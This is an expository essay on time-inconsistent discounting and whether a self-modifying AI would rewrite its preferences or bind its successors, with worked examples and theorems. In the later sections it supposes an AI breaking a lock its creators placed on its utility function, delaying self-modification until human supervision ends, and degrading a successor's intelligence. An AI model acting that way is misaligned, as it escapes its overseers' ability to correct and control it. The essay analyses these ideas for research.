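# Would a time-inconsistent AI rewrite itself or bind its successors?

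## What time-inconsistency is and why it creates a wish to be bound

An agent has time-inconsistent preferences when it will later want to abandon the plan it thinks best today, even if nothing unexpected happens in between. For example, a person resolves to start saving next month, but when next month comes, he puts it off for another month. Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, gave economists their first formal treatment of the problem. He concluded that someone free to reconsider a spending plan will generally not keep to it, even when all his expectations have come true. He also saw that a person who knows this about himself has a reason to restrict his own future choices, and may pay to do so.

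Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, raised the same question about an artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI system with broad abilities at or above the human level. Such a system might be able to rewrite its own preferences, which people mostly cannot do. Theorems on discounting and self-modification, and economic models of delegation, can show what an agent would do if it met their assumptions, but not whether any real agent meets them. Experiments on people can show how often those whose preferences reverse will pay to bind themselves. Measurements of reinforcement-learning systems and language models can show how consistent the behavior of trained systems is, but seldom whether the agent itself or its training produced that consistency.

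### Rewards, policies and weights

Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward. A reward is a number the agent receives at a step that measures how good the step was. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every history the agent may face. The agent also needs a discount function, which weights rewards according to when they arrive. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, write the weight on a reward t steps away as d(t), a number between 0 and 1 with d(0) = 1. The value of a course of events is then d(0)r₀ + d(1)r₁ + d(2)r₂ + ..., where rₜ is the reward t steps from now.

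Exponential (or geometric) discounting sets d(t) = δᵗ, so each further step of delay multiplies the weight by the same factor δ (computer scientists usually write γ). Hyperbolic discounting uses weights such as 1/(1+t), which fall steeply at short delays and slowly at long ones. Behavioural economists mostly use a simpler approximation called present bias or β–δ discounting, with weights 1, βδ, βδ², βδ³ and so on. This is exponential discounting with an extra factor β below 1 on everything after the present. Laibson, in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997), took this form from an earlier model of how one generation cares about the next and applied it to the successive selves of one person.

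These weights multiply reward (or utility) at the moment the agent experiences it, not cash, as Ericson and Laibson (2018) stress in *Intertemporal Choice*. The difference matters because an agent that can freely borrow and lend at a fixed interest rate will discount money exponentially whatever its tastes. The numbers in the next example are best read as rewards that the agent cannot move from one day to another.

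### Sixteen on Tuesday or thirty on Wednesday

Miller and Yampolskiy multiply the value of a reward t days away by 1/(1+t). On Monday, an agent knows that on Tuesday it will choose between 16 that day and 30 on Wednesday. The 16 is one day away, so it is worth 16 × 1/2 = 8. The 30 is two days away, so it is worth 30 × 1/3 = 10, and the agent wants to wait for it. On Tuesday, the 16 is immediate and worth its full value, while the 30 is a day away and worth 15, so the agent takes the 16.

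The agent has learned nothing new, and the offers are the same. Only the relative weight it gives the two days has changed. On Monday, it gave Wednesday two thirds as much weight as Tuesday, and on Tuesday it gives Wednesday half as much. With d days to go before the choice, the two options are worth 16/(1+d) and 30/(2+d), so the second is worth more whenever d exceeds 1/7. An agent that could reconsider at any moment would therefore favour the 30 until roughly three and a half hours before the choice.

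An exponential agent cannot reverse its preference in this way. On Monday it compares 16δ with 30δ², and on Tuesday it compares 16 with 30δ. Monday's numbers are Tuesday's multiplied by δ, and multiplying both sides of a comparison by the same positive number never changes which is larger. The same is true a year ahead, when the common factor is much smaller. The agent always wants the 30 if δ is above 16/30, about 0.53, and always wants the 16 if δ is below that. So being very impatient does not by itself make an agent inconsistent.

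The agent abandons its plan because the weights slide. Discounting is sliding when the weights depend only on the delay from the present, so that they move forward with the agent. It is date-anchored when the weights belong to calendar dates, so that the relative weight of two dates never changes. Strotz's example is the pleasure of champagne on 26 September. He might weight it by how far off the day is or by the fact that it is his birthday, and only the first weight changes as September approaches. Rasmusen (2008), in *Some Common Confusions about Hyperbolic Discounting*, argues that the term "hyperbolic discounting" is really about this distinction, not the shape of the curve. The numerical example supports him. If the weights 1, 1/2 and 1/3 are permanently attached to Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, then on Tuesday, Wednesday still counts for two thirds as much as Tuesday. The 30 on Wednesday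 is therefore worth 20, compared with 16 on Tuesday, and the agent waits as planned.

| Weights | Monday's values (16 / 30) | Tuesday's values (16 / 30) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, δ = 0.6 | 9.6 / 10.8 | 16 / 18 | plans to wait, waits |
| Exponential, δ = 0.5 | 8 / 7.5 | 16 / 15 | plans to take 16, takes it |
| Hyperbolic 1/(1+t), sliding | 8 / 10 | 16 / 15 | plans to wait, takes 16 |
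| β–δ with β = 0.5, δ = 1, sliding | 8 / 15 | 16 / 15 | plans to wait, takes 16 |
| Hyperbolic, anchored to dates | 8 / 10 | 16 / 20 | plans to wait, waits |

Sliding and anchored weights produce the same rankings only when they are exponential, and Strotz proved that no other sliding weights are consistent. In *Time Consistency*, Halevy (2015) distinguishes three properties. Preferences are stationary if, on a given day, delaying two payments equally never changes how the agent ranks them. They are time-invariant if the agent judges every payment by how far off it is on the day of judging. They are time-consistent if the agent ranks two dated payments the same way whichever day it judges them. Any two of these properties imply the third. The sliding hyperbolic agent is time-invariant but not stationary, so it cannot be consistent. The anchored hyperbolic agent is consistent even though it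 is neither stationary nor time-invariant.

On Tuesday, the impatient exponential agent, the hyperbolic agent and the β–δ agent in the table agree on the value of each option and make the same choice. An observer who saw only that choice could not tell which of them had changed its mind.

### What each self would pay

How the agent behaves on Monday depends on what it expects to do on Tuesday. A naive agent plans as if its later selves will follow its present plan. A sophisticated agent correctly predicts what they will choose and plans around those choices. The distinction goes back to Strotz, and *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) builds it into models of planning for use in AI. In the example, the naive agent expects 30 and the sophisticated agent expects 16, but both take the 16 if neither can influence the later choice.

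Sophisticated and naive agents behave differently when offered commitment, an act that removes or penalises options a later self would otherwise take. On Monday, the sophisticated agent values the 30 at 10 and the 16 it would otherwise end up taking at 8, so it would accept a loss of up to 2 that day to bind Tuesday's self. The naive agent would give up nothing, because it sees no need to be bound. O'Donoghue and Rabin's *Doing It Now or Later* (1999) therefore treats the use of alcohol clinics and Christmas savings clubs as evidence that people are at least somewhat sophisticated.

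Tuesday's self has the opposite preference. Staying bound would get it 30 the next day, which is worth 15 to it on Tuesday, while being free would get it 16, so it would pay up to 1 to escape. Suppose the agent pays 1.50 on Monday for the commitment and 0.50 on Tuesday for the release. It ends with 14, though it could have had 16 by making neither payment. At the highest prices the two selves would accept, it ends with 13. This is a small Dutch book, a series of trades that the agent accepts one by one but that together guarantee it a loss. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* lists vulnerability to Dutch books as a standard problem of changing tastes, and one that an agent can mitigate by making plans it never revises.

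Not every time-inconsistent agent will pay twice in this way. A fully sophisticated agent foresees both the temptation and the release, so it won't pay for a commitment that Tuesday's self will undo. A fully naive agent never buys the commitment. The agent that pays twice has what Ericson and Laibson describe as partial naivety: it knows that its later selves will be present-biased, but expects the bias to be milder than it will be. Suppose the commitment is a contract under which Tuesday's self forfeits some amount if it takes the 16. Tuesday's preference for the 16 is worth 1, so only a forfeit above 1 will hold. An agent that expects the preference to be worth only 0.30 buys a contract with a forfeit of 0.50, breaks it, and loses both the price of the contract and the forfeit.

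Skalse and Abate use nearly the same numbers to show that foresight can change behaviour even when no means of commitment is available. Joining a gym gives a reward of −1 now, and exercising gives −16 at the next step and 30 at the step after that. With weights 1/(1+t), the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1 at the outset, so joining looks worthwhile. Once the agent has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1. An agent with a naive policy therefore joins but never exercises, while one with a sophisticated policy foresees this and does not join. Skalse and Abate also define a resolute policy, which maximises value as calculated at the start and ignores later changes of preference, so the agent joins and exercises. With exponential weights all three policies are optimal, which is why researchers have never needed to distinguish them in standard reinforcement learning.

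In some environments, a resolute agent must track how much time has passed since it made its plan, because sticking to the plan requires different actions in the same situation at different times. Naive and sophisticated policies never need to track this.

O'Donoghue and Rabin find that sophistication can help or hurt. It helps when a task is unpleasant right away, because a sophisticated person knows they would keep putting it off and so gets on with it. It can hurt when the reward is immediate but waiting would be better. The person expects to give in near the end, so they see less point in holding out until then and give in a little earlier. Foreseeing that too, they may give in earlier still, and so on until they give in at the start.

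### Reversals that are not inconsistency

An agent can reverse its choices without having inconsistent preferences. Ericson and Laibson discuss a perfectly patient agent that fears promised rewards may never arrive and doesn't know how large that risk is. The longer a promise survives, the safer it looks, so the agent's choices look like hyperbolic discounting. Yet the agent sees no value in commitment, because its later selves will only be responding to what they have learned, as it would want them to. In other models, people with consistent preferences do want commitment, because they find it unpleasant to resist temptation. Such a person may pay to have a temptation put out of sight even though he would have resisted it.

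Halevy's experiment suggests how much this matters in practice. Students at the University of British Columbia chose between $100 immediately and amounts from $99 to $110 a week later, then between the same sums with both payments delayed by four weeks (a parallel set of questions used about $10). Four weeks later they chose again. Most studies of present bias had questioned people in only one session. Of the 117 students in the main analysis, more than half were time-consistent, but only about three quarters of those had stationary preferences, and about half of the inconsistent students had stationary preferences too. A single session would therefore have misclassified many consistent students as inconsistent and many inconsistent students as consistent. The payments were in money, and Halevy acknowledges that unforeseen needs for cash may explain some of the changes, though he thinks a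 substantial gap remains.

### Three remedies

If Monday's self wants the 30 and expects Tuesday's self to take the 16, it can bind the later self's actions, change that self's preferences, or give the choice to somebody else.

Binding changes the options a future self will have. Strotz distinguished irrevocable commitments from penalties on a future self that misbehaves, and said he took his salary in twelve instalments instead of nine, although he could have used the interest. Laibson's model has a less obvious device, an illiquid asset whose owner must start the sale one period before the money arrives, so the tempted self cannot spend the proceeds. He estimated that over two thirds of the $28.5 trillion in domestic assets held by American households at the end of 1994 were illiquid, though people also hold houses and pensions for other reasons.

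The later self may find a way out of the commitment. If it is a contract with an outsider, Tuesday's self will offer up to 1 to cancel it, and the outsider may well accept. Laibson notes that over any finite run of periods such contracts unwind from the last period backwards, and that American courts generally will not enforce a pure penalty of this kind. Even a commitment that holds has a drawback, because a person who has closed off an option cannot use it when circumstances change. Strotz thought that people would bind themselves far more often if they were sure of their future tastes and opportunities.

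The second remedy changes what Tuesday's self wants and leaves its options alone. For an artificial agent, this is a form of self-modification, in which the agent changes its own future policy or utility function (the function that scores outcomes for it). *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) models each action as both a move in the world and a choice of the policy or utility function that will govern the next step. Ordinary learning does not count as self-modification, because a program that updates its estimates of which actions work best can change its behaviour while still following one fixed rule from histories to actions. In the example, Monday's self would have Tuesday's self give Tuesday a weight of 1/2 and Wednesday a weight of 1/3, so that the values stay at 8 and 10. Which preferences an agent should fix is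 a harder question in less simple cases.

Strotz described a human counterpart in which the change comes from outside. He supposed that parents and social pressure teach children to replace their steep discounting with something closer to exponential discounting. In some people the training changes their tastes, and commitment no longer attracts them. Others have only learned to behave consistently, so they sometimes splurge and still bind themselves when they can.

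Strotz mentions two ways of handing the choice to someone else, the financial managers whom actors employ and the irrevocable trust. Monday's self could instruct a trustee to collect the 30. But this works only if the trustee has an incentive to refuse when Tuesday's self asks for the 16.

A successor is whatever acts after the agent, such as its later self, a modified version, a copy, a new system it builds, or a trustee. Everitt and colleagues start from an argument by the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro that intelligent systems will tend to preserve their present goals so that future versions will work towards them. But if an agent with sliding weights leaves its goal unchanged, its successors will work against its present goals. A perfect copy of Monday's agent, with the same formula 1/(1+t) counted from its own present, will take the 16 when Tuesday comes.

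## The argument that a time-inconsistent AI would rewrite itself

An agent that can edit itself does not have to leave Tuesday's choice to a perfect copy. It could pass on different preferences instead, and several authors have argued that it would. Their reasoning comes down to four premises:

1. The agent foresees that its later self will choose differently from how it now wants that self to choose.
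2. It judges the later choice by its present preferences.
3. It can change the preferences its later self will have.
4. The change costs it less than the loss it expects if it stays as it is.

If all four hold, an agent that acts on its preferences will make the change. In the example of 16 on Tuesday or 30 on Wednesday, a rewrite that made Tuesday's self wait would be worth up to 2 to Monday's self, as much as a commitment would be.

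The conclusion follows from the four premises, so an agent that leaves its inconsistency alone must fail to satisfy at least one of them. The argument can help identify which. It cannot show how many agents would satisfy all four, or whether any existing system does, because that depends on how people build and train them.

The argument requires foresight, which excludes naive agents, but some definitions of time inconsistency make this easy to miss. *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline*, a post about penalising AI systems for their side effects, calls an agent time-inconsistent between two times if at the earlier one it would give something up to constrain its choices at the later one. By that definition, every time-inconsistent agent wants to be bound, and a naive agent that keeps breaking its plans counts as consistent because it would give up nothing to constrain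 itself.

### Omohundro's route from exploitation to rationality

The general idea that an AI would repair its own irrationality goes back to two papers by Omohundro and the talks he gave about them. According to *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), self-improvement makes systems converge on the rational agent of von Neumann's economics. *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) adds that such systems will come to represent their goals as utility functions. Omohundro calls these tendencies "drives", meaning they will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them.

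The older theorems of von Neumann and others start from axioms that a rational agent is supposed to accept. Omohundro (2007), in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, conceded that an AI with a complicated history might not obey any particular axioms, so he argued from what an agent loses by breaking them. He defined a vulnerability as something that uses up an agent's resources with no benefit from the agent's own point of view. Suppose an agent prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley. It will drive in a circle, wasting time and fuel, and end where it started. Omohundro said that an agent with no vulnerabilities of this or related kinds must behave as if it were maximising expected utility.

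Omohundro then asked what would remove the vulnerabilities. As a boy he had watched a bird attack its reflection in a shiny car bumper for hours, and it came back every day for a month. If the species had evolved among such bumpers, males that ignored them would have left more offspring and the habit would have died out. But evolution acts only on situations that arise. His *AGI-08 Talk* (given in 2008, published in 2009) explains that markets have the same limitation, because competitors put pressure only on the weaknesses they are currently exploiting. A system that could inspect its own design would also consider weaknesses that nobody had exploited yet, and would have a reason to remove them all in advance. Omohundro added the condition that removing them must not take too many resources, which is premise 4 in another form.

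These arguments are not about discounting. Neither the abstracts of the two papers nor the AGI-08 talk mentions it. The Summit talk distinguishes choices with known outcomes, known odds (a roulette wheel) and unknown odds (a horse race). The agent with weights 1/(1+t) can pass the tests for all three on Monday and again on Tuesday, because on each day its preferences are not circular and it can bet sensibly. The problem is that its preferences on Monday can conflict with its preferences on Tuesday.

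Time-inconsistency is clearly a vulnerability in Omohundro's sense for the partially naive agent that pays first for a commitment and then for its release. But a system that examined itself closely enough to find this weakness would also learn how its later selves will choose, and that knowledge would stop it from paying twice, even if its preferences stayed the same. Monday's self would still lose 2 when Tuesday's self takes the 16, but Tuesday's self does not regard that as a loss. The threat of exploitation is therefore a good reason for an agent to predict itself better, but a much weaker reason to rewrite itself.

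Omohundro also expected an AI to protect its utility function, for example by keeping copies in safe places. He allowed a few odd exceptions, such as an agent that makes itself value retaliation in order to deter attackers. An agent with sliding weights is another exception, because keeping its formula would work against its present goals.

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) wrote that the case for Omohundro's drives had been purely philosophical, and they supplied a mathematical model. Their theorems describe when an agent will seize resources. The agent in the model picks its whole sequence of actions at the start and cares only about the final state of the universe. It has no discount function and no later self that could reconsider, so the model cannot represent time-inconsistency.

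### How discounting came into the argument

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made the connection with discounting in *Against Discount Rates*, a blog post of 21 January 2008. According to a summary reproduced by MinibearRex (2011), in *[SEQ RERUN] Against Discount Rates*, his main claim is that we should not care less about the future than about the present. Yudkowsky pointed out that a discount rate of 5% a year implies that saving one person from torture today is worth the torture of 168 people a century later. He thought non-exponential discounting was even worse, because it puts an agent in conflict with its future selves. For example, the self of 2008 pays a dollar to ensure it gets option A in 2011 instead of option B in 2010, and the self of 2009 pays another dollar to switch back to B.

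Yudkowsky blamed time inconsistency on any discount curve other than the exponential. Rasmusen would insist that this is true only if the weights depend on how far away a date is, rather than on the date itself. Yudkowsky wanted people to stop discounting the future for its own sake, which is a different remedy from self-modification. An agent that already discounts, and judges changes to itself by its present weights, has no reason to stop discounting. It would want its later selves to keep the weights it now gives each date.

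A reader of the post went further and imagined an agent that gives full weight to benefits in the coming year, half weight to those in the following 99 years, and none to anything later. If the agent could modify itself, it would want to replace the moving "now" in its preferences with the fixed date of the modification.

In 2019, Miller and Yampolskiy knew of no model of an agent that could spend resources to make its own preferences consistent, and they guessed that economists had neglected the case because people can rarely do it. They started from one of Omohundro's exceptions, in which an AI that is open to blackmail might gain by giving itself an intrinsic dislike of giving in, provided that the blackmailer can see the change. More generally, an AI might alter its utility function to improve how other agents behave. A time-inconsistent AI would regard its future selves as, in some sense,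 other agents, so it might alter its preferences to improve how they behave.

The comparison between future selves and blackmailers holds, and self-modification in one respect works more easily on future selves. A blackmailer has to observe the change, believe it and respond to it, while a later self simply has the new preferences.

Miller and Yampolskiy also considered how an AI might become time-inconsistent. If its utility function emerges unpredictably from its code, they think it will almost certainly be inconsistent, since most ways of discounting are. If the function is based on human preferences, it may inherit human inconsistency. They urge programmers who can choose the function to choose a consistent one. Their claim about emergence is the weakest of these, because training does not pick a discount curve at random, even though most possible curves are not exponential and are therefore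 inconsistent. An AI that did not discount at all would also be consistent.

### Why present preferences should decide

Some authors treat premise 2 as true by definition. In a comment on Armstrong's *Resolving human inconsistency in a simple model* (2017), the researcher Vanessa Kosoy reasoned that if an agent following some utility function has to design a new agent now, it will rationally design one that follows the same function. Miller and Yampolskiy similarly argue that a rational agent cannot be content for its future self to choose differently. If it were, the weights that count against those choices would not really be its own.

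The definition guarantees only that Monday's self ranks the 30 above the 16. Whether the agent applies that ranking when it considers editing itself depends on how it makes decisions. If it scored each possible future by the preferences it would have in that future, it would see no reason to rewrite itself, because its Tuesday self would get the option it liked best.

In a more recent objection, *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that a rational agent need not tend to preserve its goals. An agent that abandons a goal becomes worse at achieving it, but by then it no longer has that goal, so it never fails to take the means to a goal it currently holds. On their view, preserving a goal may still be sensible, but abandoning one doesn't violate instrumental rationality.

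If they are right, a time-inconsistent agent that let its preferences drift would not be irrational. But the prediction that a time-inconsistent agent would rewrite itself could still be correct. On Monday the agent still holds Monday's preferences, and if its design makes it choose whatever scores highest by those preferences, it will give something up to rewrite itself, whether or not rationality requires it to. The objection does count against the assumption that a sufficiently rational AI must rewrite itself because it is rational.

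### Selves that disagree without fighting

Miller and Yampolskiy themselves deny that time-inconsistency is irrational, at least in the economic sense. Economists call an agent rational if it can compare any two options, its preferences are not circular, and it chooses what it most prefers. A hyperbolic discounter can meet these conditions at every moment. Exponential discounting is an extra assumption, and Paul Samuelson, who introduced it in 1937, stressed how arbitrary it was. Miller and Yampolskiy add that two people are not irrational for wanting different things, and they view a person's earlier and later selves the same way.

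Critics of this defence reply that a person's selves are more closely connected than two strangers, and that a hyperbolic discounter can work out today which of today's deals it will later pay to undo. This foresight also lets it decline those deals. As one reader pointed out about Yudkowsky's example, the self of 2009 moves last, so the self of 2008 should keep its dollar.

The same reader objected to the talk of war, because selves with different goals can bargain or make commitments that a third party enforces. Suppose Monday's self can set aside 1.20 of its own reward for a trustee to pay to Tuesday's self if Tuesday's self waits for the 30. Tuesday's self then values waiting at 15 + 1.20 = 16.20, which is more than the 16 it would get by not waiting. Monday's self gives up 1.20 and values the payment a day later at 0.60, so the arrangement is worth 10 − 1.20 + 0.60 = 9.40 to it, compared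 with 8 if it does nothing. The arrangement therefore benefits both selves without changing their preferences.

A convention can work without the trustee if the choice recurs. Suppose the agent faces the same offer every Tuesday. This Tuesday's self gives up 1 by waiting. From a week away, it values next Tuesday's 16 at 2 and the 30 on the following day at about 3.33, so it gains about 1.33 if its successor waits too. If each self believes that a single lapse would end the practice, each has a reason to keep it going. The convention fails if there is a known last Tuesday, because that day's self will take the 16, so the self before it has no reason to wait, and the same reasoning applies back to the first Tuesday. It also fails if a self thinks it can lapse once and still count on its successors to wait.

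The reader also mentioned timeless decision theory, in which an agent chooses as if it were deciding what every instance of its decision procedure will do. Under that theory, even the self of 2008 might have some bargaining power over the self of 2009, but the reader thought the theory made the problem harder to solve.

These arrangements make premise 4 harder to satisfy. With the trustee available, Monday's self already has 9.40, and a perfect rewrite would bring it to 10. The rewrite is therefore worth at most 0.60 to it, rather than 2.

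### Six reasons for leaving the preferences alone

Miller and Yampolskiy list six reasons why an AI might not rewrite itself, or at least not immediately. One is that it might be unable to, perhaps because its creators locked its utility function once they were satisfied that it matched human needs. Omohundro doubted that any such lock would hold, since a capable system would treat it as a problem to solve. But how hard the system tries should depend on how much it would gain. Monday's self gains at most 2, so in that case a lock is good enough if Monday's self would have to give up more than 2 to break it.

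An AI might also be able to change its preferences but not want to. If it simply dislikes modifying itself, a large enough benefit will outweigh that dislike. Miller and Yampolskiy's other illustration is less convincing. They imagine someone who most wants to marry a very charitable person but is somewhat bothered that such people put strangers before their families. This person might decline to remove the irritation, because doing so would mean no longer minding neglect. But these two attitudes conflict at a single moment, and removing one would change what the person cares about now. The AI's Monday self, by contrast, can fix the weights for Tuesday and Wednesday without giving up anything it cares about on Monday. The illustration would apply only if the AI could not change its discounting without changing its other goals.

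Binding the later self by other means is the most serious alternative to a rewrite. Besides ordinary commitments, Miller and Yampolskiy describe an AI that reduces its future self's intelligence or corrupts its information. The weakened self would know what its past self wanted, mostly share those aims, and realise that its past self had been the better judge, so it might follow the old plan for fear of making a bad mistake. In the running example, Tuesday's self loses only 1 by deferring, so even a modest risk of error could persuade it to defer. But the damage would also affect every other decision the later self had to make. Miller and Yampolskiy acknowledge this danger, and also that the method fails if the future is too varied for the past self to leave usable instructions. The method therefore suits narrow and predictable tasks, but for those a simple commitment would usually sacrifice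 less.

Their strangest reason comes from relativity. The repair they propose makes the AI's weights depend on the time elapsed since the modification, but clocks run at different rates if they move fast relative to each other or sit in different gravitational fields. A copy that travelled to another solar system and back at high speed would have experienced less time than the original, and might favour different trade-offs. A later self that was only partly bound might even travel near a black hole to change its own elapsed time. An AI could avoid most of these problems by naming one clock in its preferences and having every copy calculate what that clock reads. The discrepancies are minute for a system that stays on Earth.

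The two remaining reasons are for delaying the change. An AI under human supervision might wait until the supervision had ended. This assumes that it plans far ahead and has aims its supervisors would oppose, neither of which follows from time-inconsistency. An AI in the middle of an intelligence explosion, a rapid run of self-improvements, might be too busy. The expansion of the universe puts resources permanently out of reach, so the AI would lose some of them even in the few nanoseconds needed for the change.

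Miller and Yampolskiy do not discuss what such an agent would lose by waiting. If Monday's self leaves the rewrite to Tuesday's self, Tuesday's self will decide which preferences to fix, and it prefers the 16. With every delay, the decision falls to a self with somewhat different aims, so an agent that foresees this has a reason to act early.

An agent that does not foresee its own time inconsistency may never rewrite itself. Suppose the rewrite lowers the agent's utility by 1 on the day the agent does it and raises it by 0.50 on every day after that. If the agent weights utility t days away by 1/(1+t), ten days of gains outweigh the loss. But waiting until tomorrow halves the loss in today's terms, from 1 to 0.50, and gives up only tomorrow's gain, which is worth 0.25 today. A naive agent therefore prefers to wait, and it reaches the same conclusion the next day. A sophisticated agent knows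 that tomorrow's self will also be tempted to wait, so it cannot count on losing only one day's gain.

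## Theorems on consistent discounting and the cost of inconsistency

An agent that always puts off rewriting itself loses a little with each delay. In *Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) used a simple example to show that an agent can lose everything by delaying in a worse environment. They also established exactly which discount weights prevent such reversals of plan, and how much an agent can lose if its weights fall short of that standard. They gave fuller proofs in *General Time Consistent Discounting* (2013), published in a computer science journal in 2014.

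### A column of weights for every age

Economists had mostly assumed that an agent uses the same sliding weights all its life. Lattimore and Hutter let the agent use a different list of weights at every step. People seem to do something like this, since children plan a few months ahead and adults think about retirement.

They arrange the lists side by side in an infinite table, the discount matrix. Column k holds the weights the agent uses at age k, and the entry dᵏₜ is the weight that the agent of age k gives to a reward arriving at date t. For the agent with sliding weights 1/(1+t) that plans on Monday to wait for 30 and takes 16 on Tuesday, the corner of the matrix looks like this:

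| Reward arrives on | Monday's column | Tuesday's column | Wednesday's column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1 | – | – |
| Tuesday | 1/2 | 1 | – |
| Wednesday | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 |

The dashes stand for dates that have passed, whose weights cannot affect any choice.

Lattimore and Hutter call a discount matrix time-consistent if, in every environment, all its columns agree on which policies are best for the remaining steps. Requiring agreement in every environment is a strong condition. Suppose the agent in the table must choose between 16 on Tuesday and some other amount on Wednesday. On Monday it wants to wait if the later amount is above 24, but on Tuesday it wants to wait only if that amount is above 32. The two selves disagree only about amounts between 24 and 32, so an agent with inconsistent weights could go a long time without reversing a plan.

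### Which weights are consistent

Theorem 13 (in both versions) states that a matrix is time-consistent exactly when the column for each age is a positive multiple of the first column from that age on. That is, for every age k there is a positive number αₖ such that dᵏₜ = αₖd¹ₜ for all dates t ≥ k.

One direction of the proof is short. The value of a policy is a sum of expected rewards, each multiplied by its weight. If the later self's weights are all αₖ times the first self's, then the value it gives each policy still available is also αₖ times the first self's, so both selves rank those policies the same way.

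For the other direction, if some column is not a rescaling of the first, then two dates have different relative weights in the two columns. (If a date has zero weight in one column but not in the other, the two selves disagree about a reward on that date alone, because only one of them cares about it.) Let the agent choose between a reward r at the earlier date and a reward of 1 at the later date. Each self prefers to wait if r is below the later date's weight divided by the earlier date's. The two selves have different ratios, so for any r between them, one self prefers to wait and the other does not, and the matrix is inconsistent. The offer of 16 or 30 corresponds to r = 16/30, about 0.53, which lies between the 2/3 of Monday's column and the 1/2 of Tuesday's.

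This theorem implies that only exponential sliding weights are consistent. If the weights slide, the agent at age 2 gives date t+1 the weight that it gave date t at age 1, so d²ₜ₊₁ = d¹ₜ. If they are also consistent, d²ₜ₊₁ = α₂d¹ₜ₊₁. Equating the two gives d¹ₜ₊₁ = d¹ₜ/α₂ at every date, so each further step multiplies the weight by the same factor, γ = 1/α₂.

Strotz had reached this result in continuous time by a different route. He considered a person spreading a fixed stock of consumption over time. Under the best plan, a little extra consumption is equally valuable at every date after weighting, so the proportional rate at which the weights fall determines how consumption should change over time. When the person reconsiders the plan later, he will confirm it only if the weights on the remaining dates fall at the same proportional rates as before. He will confirm it every time he reconsiders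 only if that rate is constant, which makes the weights exponential. Strotz called this the harmony case and remarked that the proof gives a person no reason to have such weights.

An agent that discounts exponentially at every moment can still be inconsistent if its discount factor changes. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (Gan, Hennes and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an agent that must choose between a reward of 100 at step 3 and 110 at step 4. At step 0 its discount factor is 0.95, which makes the options worth about 85.7 and 89.6, so it plans to wait. By step 1 its factor has dropped to 0.75, which makes them worth about 56.3 and 46.4, so it takes the 100. Its preference can reverse because the weights it gives future rewards at step 1 are not a constant multiple of those it gave them at step 0.

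An agent with date-anchored weights can become more patient with age and still be consistent. In *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, Hutter (2006) measured how far an agent looks ahead by the number of steps that contain half of its remaining weight. For exponential weights this number is constant, at about 14 when γ = 0.95. For weights of 1/(t(t+1)) on date t, it equals the agent's age, so the agent looks 10 steps ahead at step 10 and 100 steps ahead at step 100 without becoming inconsistent. Hutter thought this a fair description of people, who seldom plan for more years than they have lived. An agent that keeps looking further ahead also keeps finding it worthwhile to explore, while an exponential agent may settle for an inferior option because the benefit of learning more would come too late.

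Some economists use "time consistency" in a narrower sense that would exclude this agent. Millner and Heal (2018) point out that several studies test for stationarity and time-invariance together. Their paper also extends Halevy's result on the three properties to whole streams of consumption.

### The agent that always waits

To show how badly inconsistent weights can turn out, Lattimore and Hutter use an agent that walks along a corridor. At each step it can go up and collect a reward, after which it can collect nothing more, or move right and collect nothing at that step. The reward for going up is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on, rising toward 1 but never reaching it.

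The agent has a constant horizon of two steps (H = 2), so it gives a weight of 1 to the current step and the next one, and 0 to everything later. At step 1 it can have 1/2 now or 2/3 at the next step, so it moves right and plans to go up at step 2. At step 2 it can have 2/3 now or 3/4 at the next step, so it moves right again. The same thing happens at every step, so the agent never earns anything.

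An exponential agent with γ = 0.9 does much better. Seen from step 1, going up at steps 1, 2, 3 and 4 is worth 0.5, 0.6, 0.6075 and 0.5832 respectively, so the agent plans to go up at step 3. When it reaches step 3, it still prefers to go up, and it collects 3/4.

The failure depends on the corridor as well as the weights. The agent with sliding weights 1/(1+t) is also inconsistent, but it would go up at step 1, because waiting a step halves the value of a reward that is only a third larger. Lattimore and Hutter note that game-playing programs commonly search to a fixed depth and that this seldom seems to harm their play, presumably because few games reward delay in this way.

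Endless postponement does not prove inconsistency either. An immortal agent that gave every date the same weight would be consistent, but it would have no best step at which to go up, because waiting one more step would always earn more reward. Hutter discusses a nearly identical case: an agent that lives for m steps should wait until step m, so the best policy approaches "never" as m grows. To exclude such cases, Lattimore and Hutter assume that rewards in the distant future add a vanishing amount to what each self expects. Any weights with a finite sum satisfy this. The hyperbolic weights 1/(1+t) have an infinite sum, so the theorems apply to them only where the rewards themselves dwindle. Raising 1+t to a power slightly above 1 makes the sum finite.

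Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017), in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIµ Implementation*, reproduced several theoretical results about discounting in a simulation. They tested exponential, hyperbolic and power-law discounting in a planning agent that already knew how its environment worked. Because they chose the discount functions themselves, their experiment can check what follows from a discount function but not how an agent would come to have one.

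### How much the first self can lose

The corridor agent's columns are very far from rescalings of each other. Theorem 15 concerns agents that are closer to consistency. It measures the loss from inconsistency as the first self's regret, which is the value of the best policy minus the value of what the agent will actually do, both calculated with the first self's weights. The agent is naive, so each self takes the first step of the plan that looks best to it. Monday's self expects 10 and gets 8, so its regret is 2. The corridor agent's regret is 2/3, which is all the value its first self expected.

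The theorem bounds regret by the differences between neighbouring columns. Let D(k, k+1) be the sum of the absolute differences between columns k and k+1, over all dates from k+1 on. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, then in the journal version

regret ≤ ε + D(1,2) + D(2,3) + ... + D(t−1,t),

where t is a date after which nothing that can happen is worth more than ε to the first self. (The 2011 version has an extra term, the distance between columns 1 and t.)

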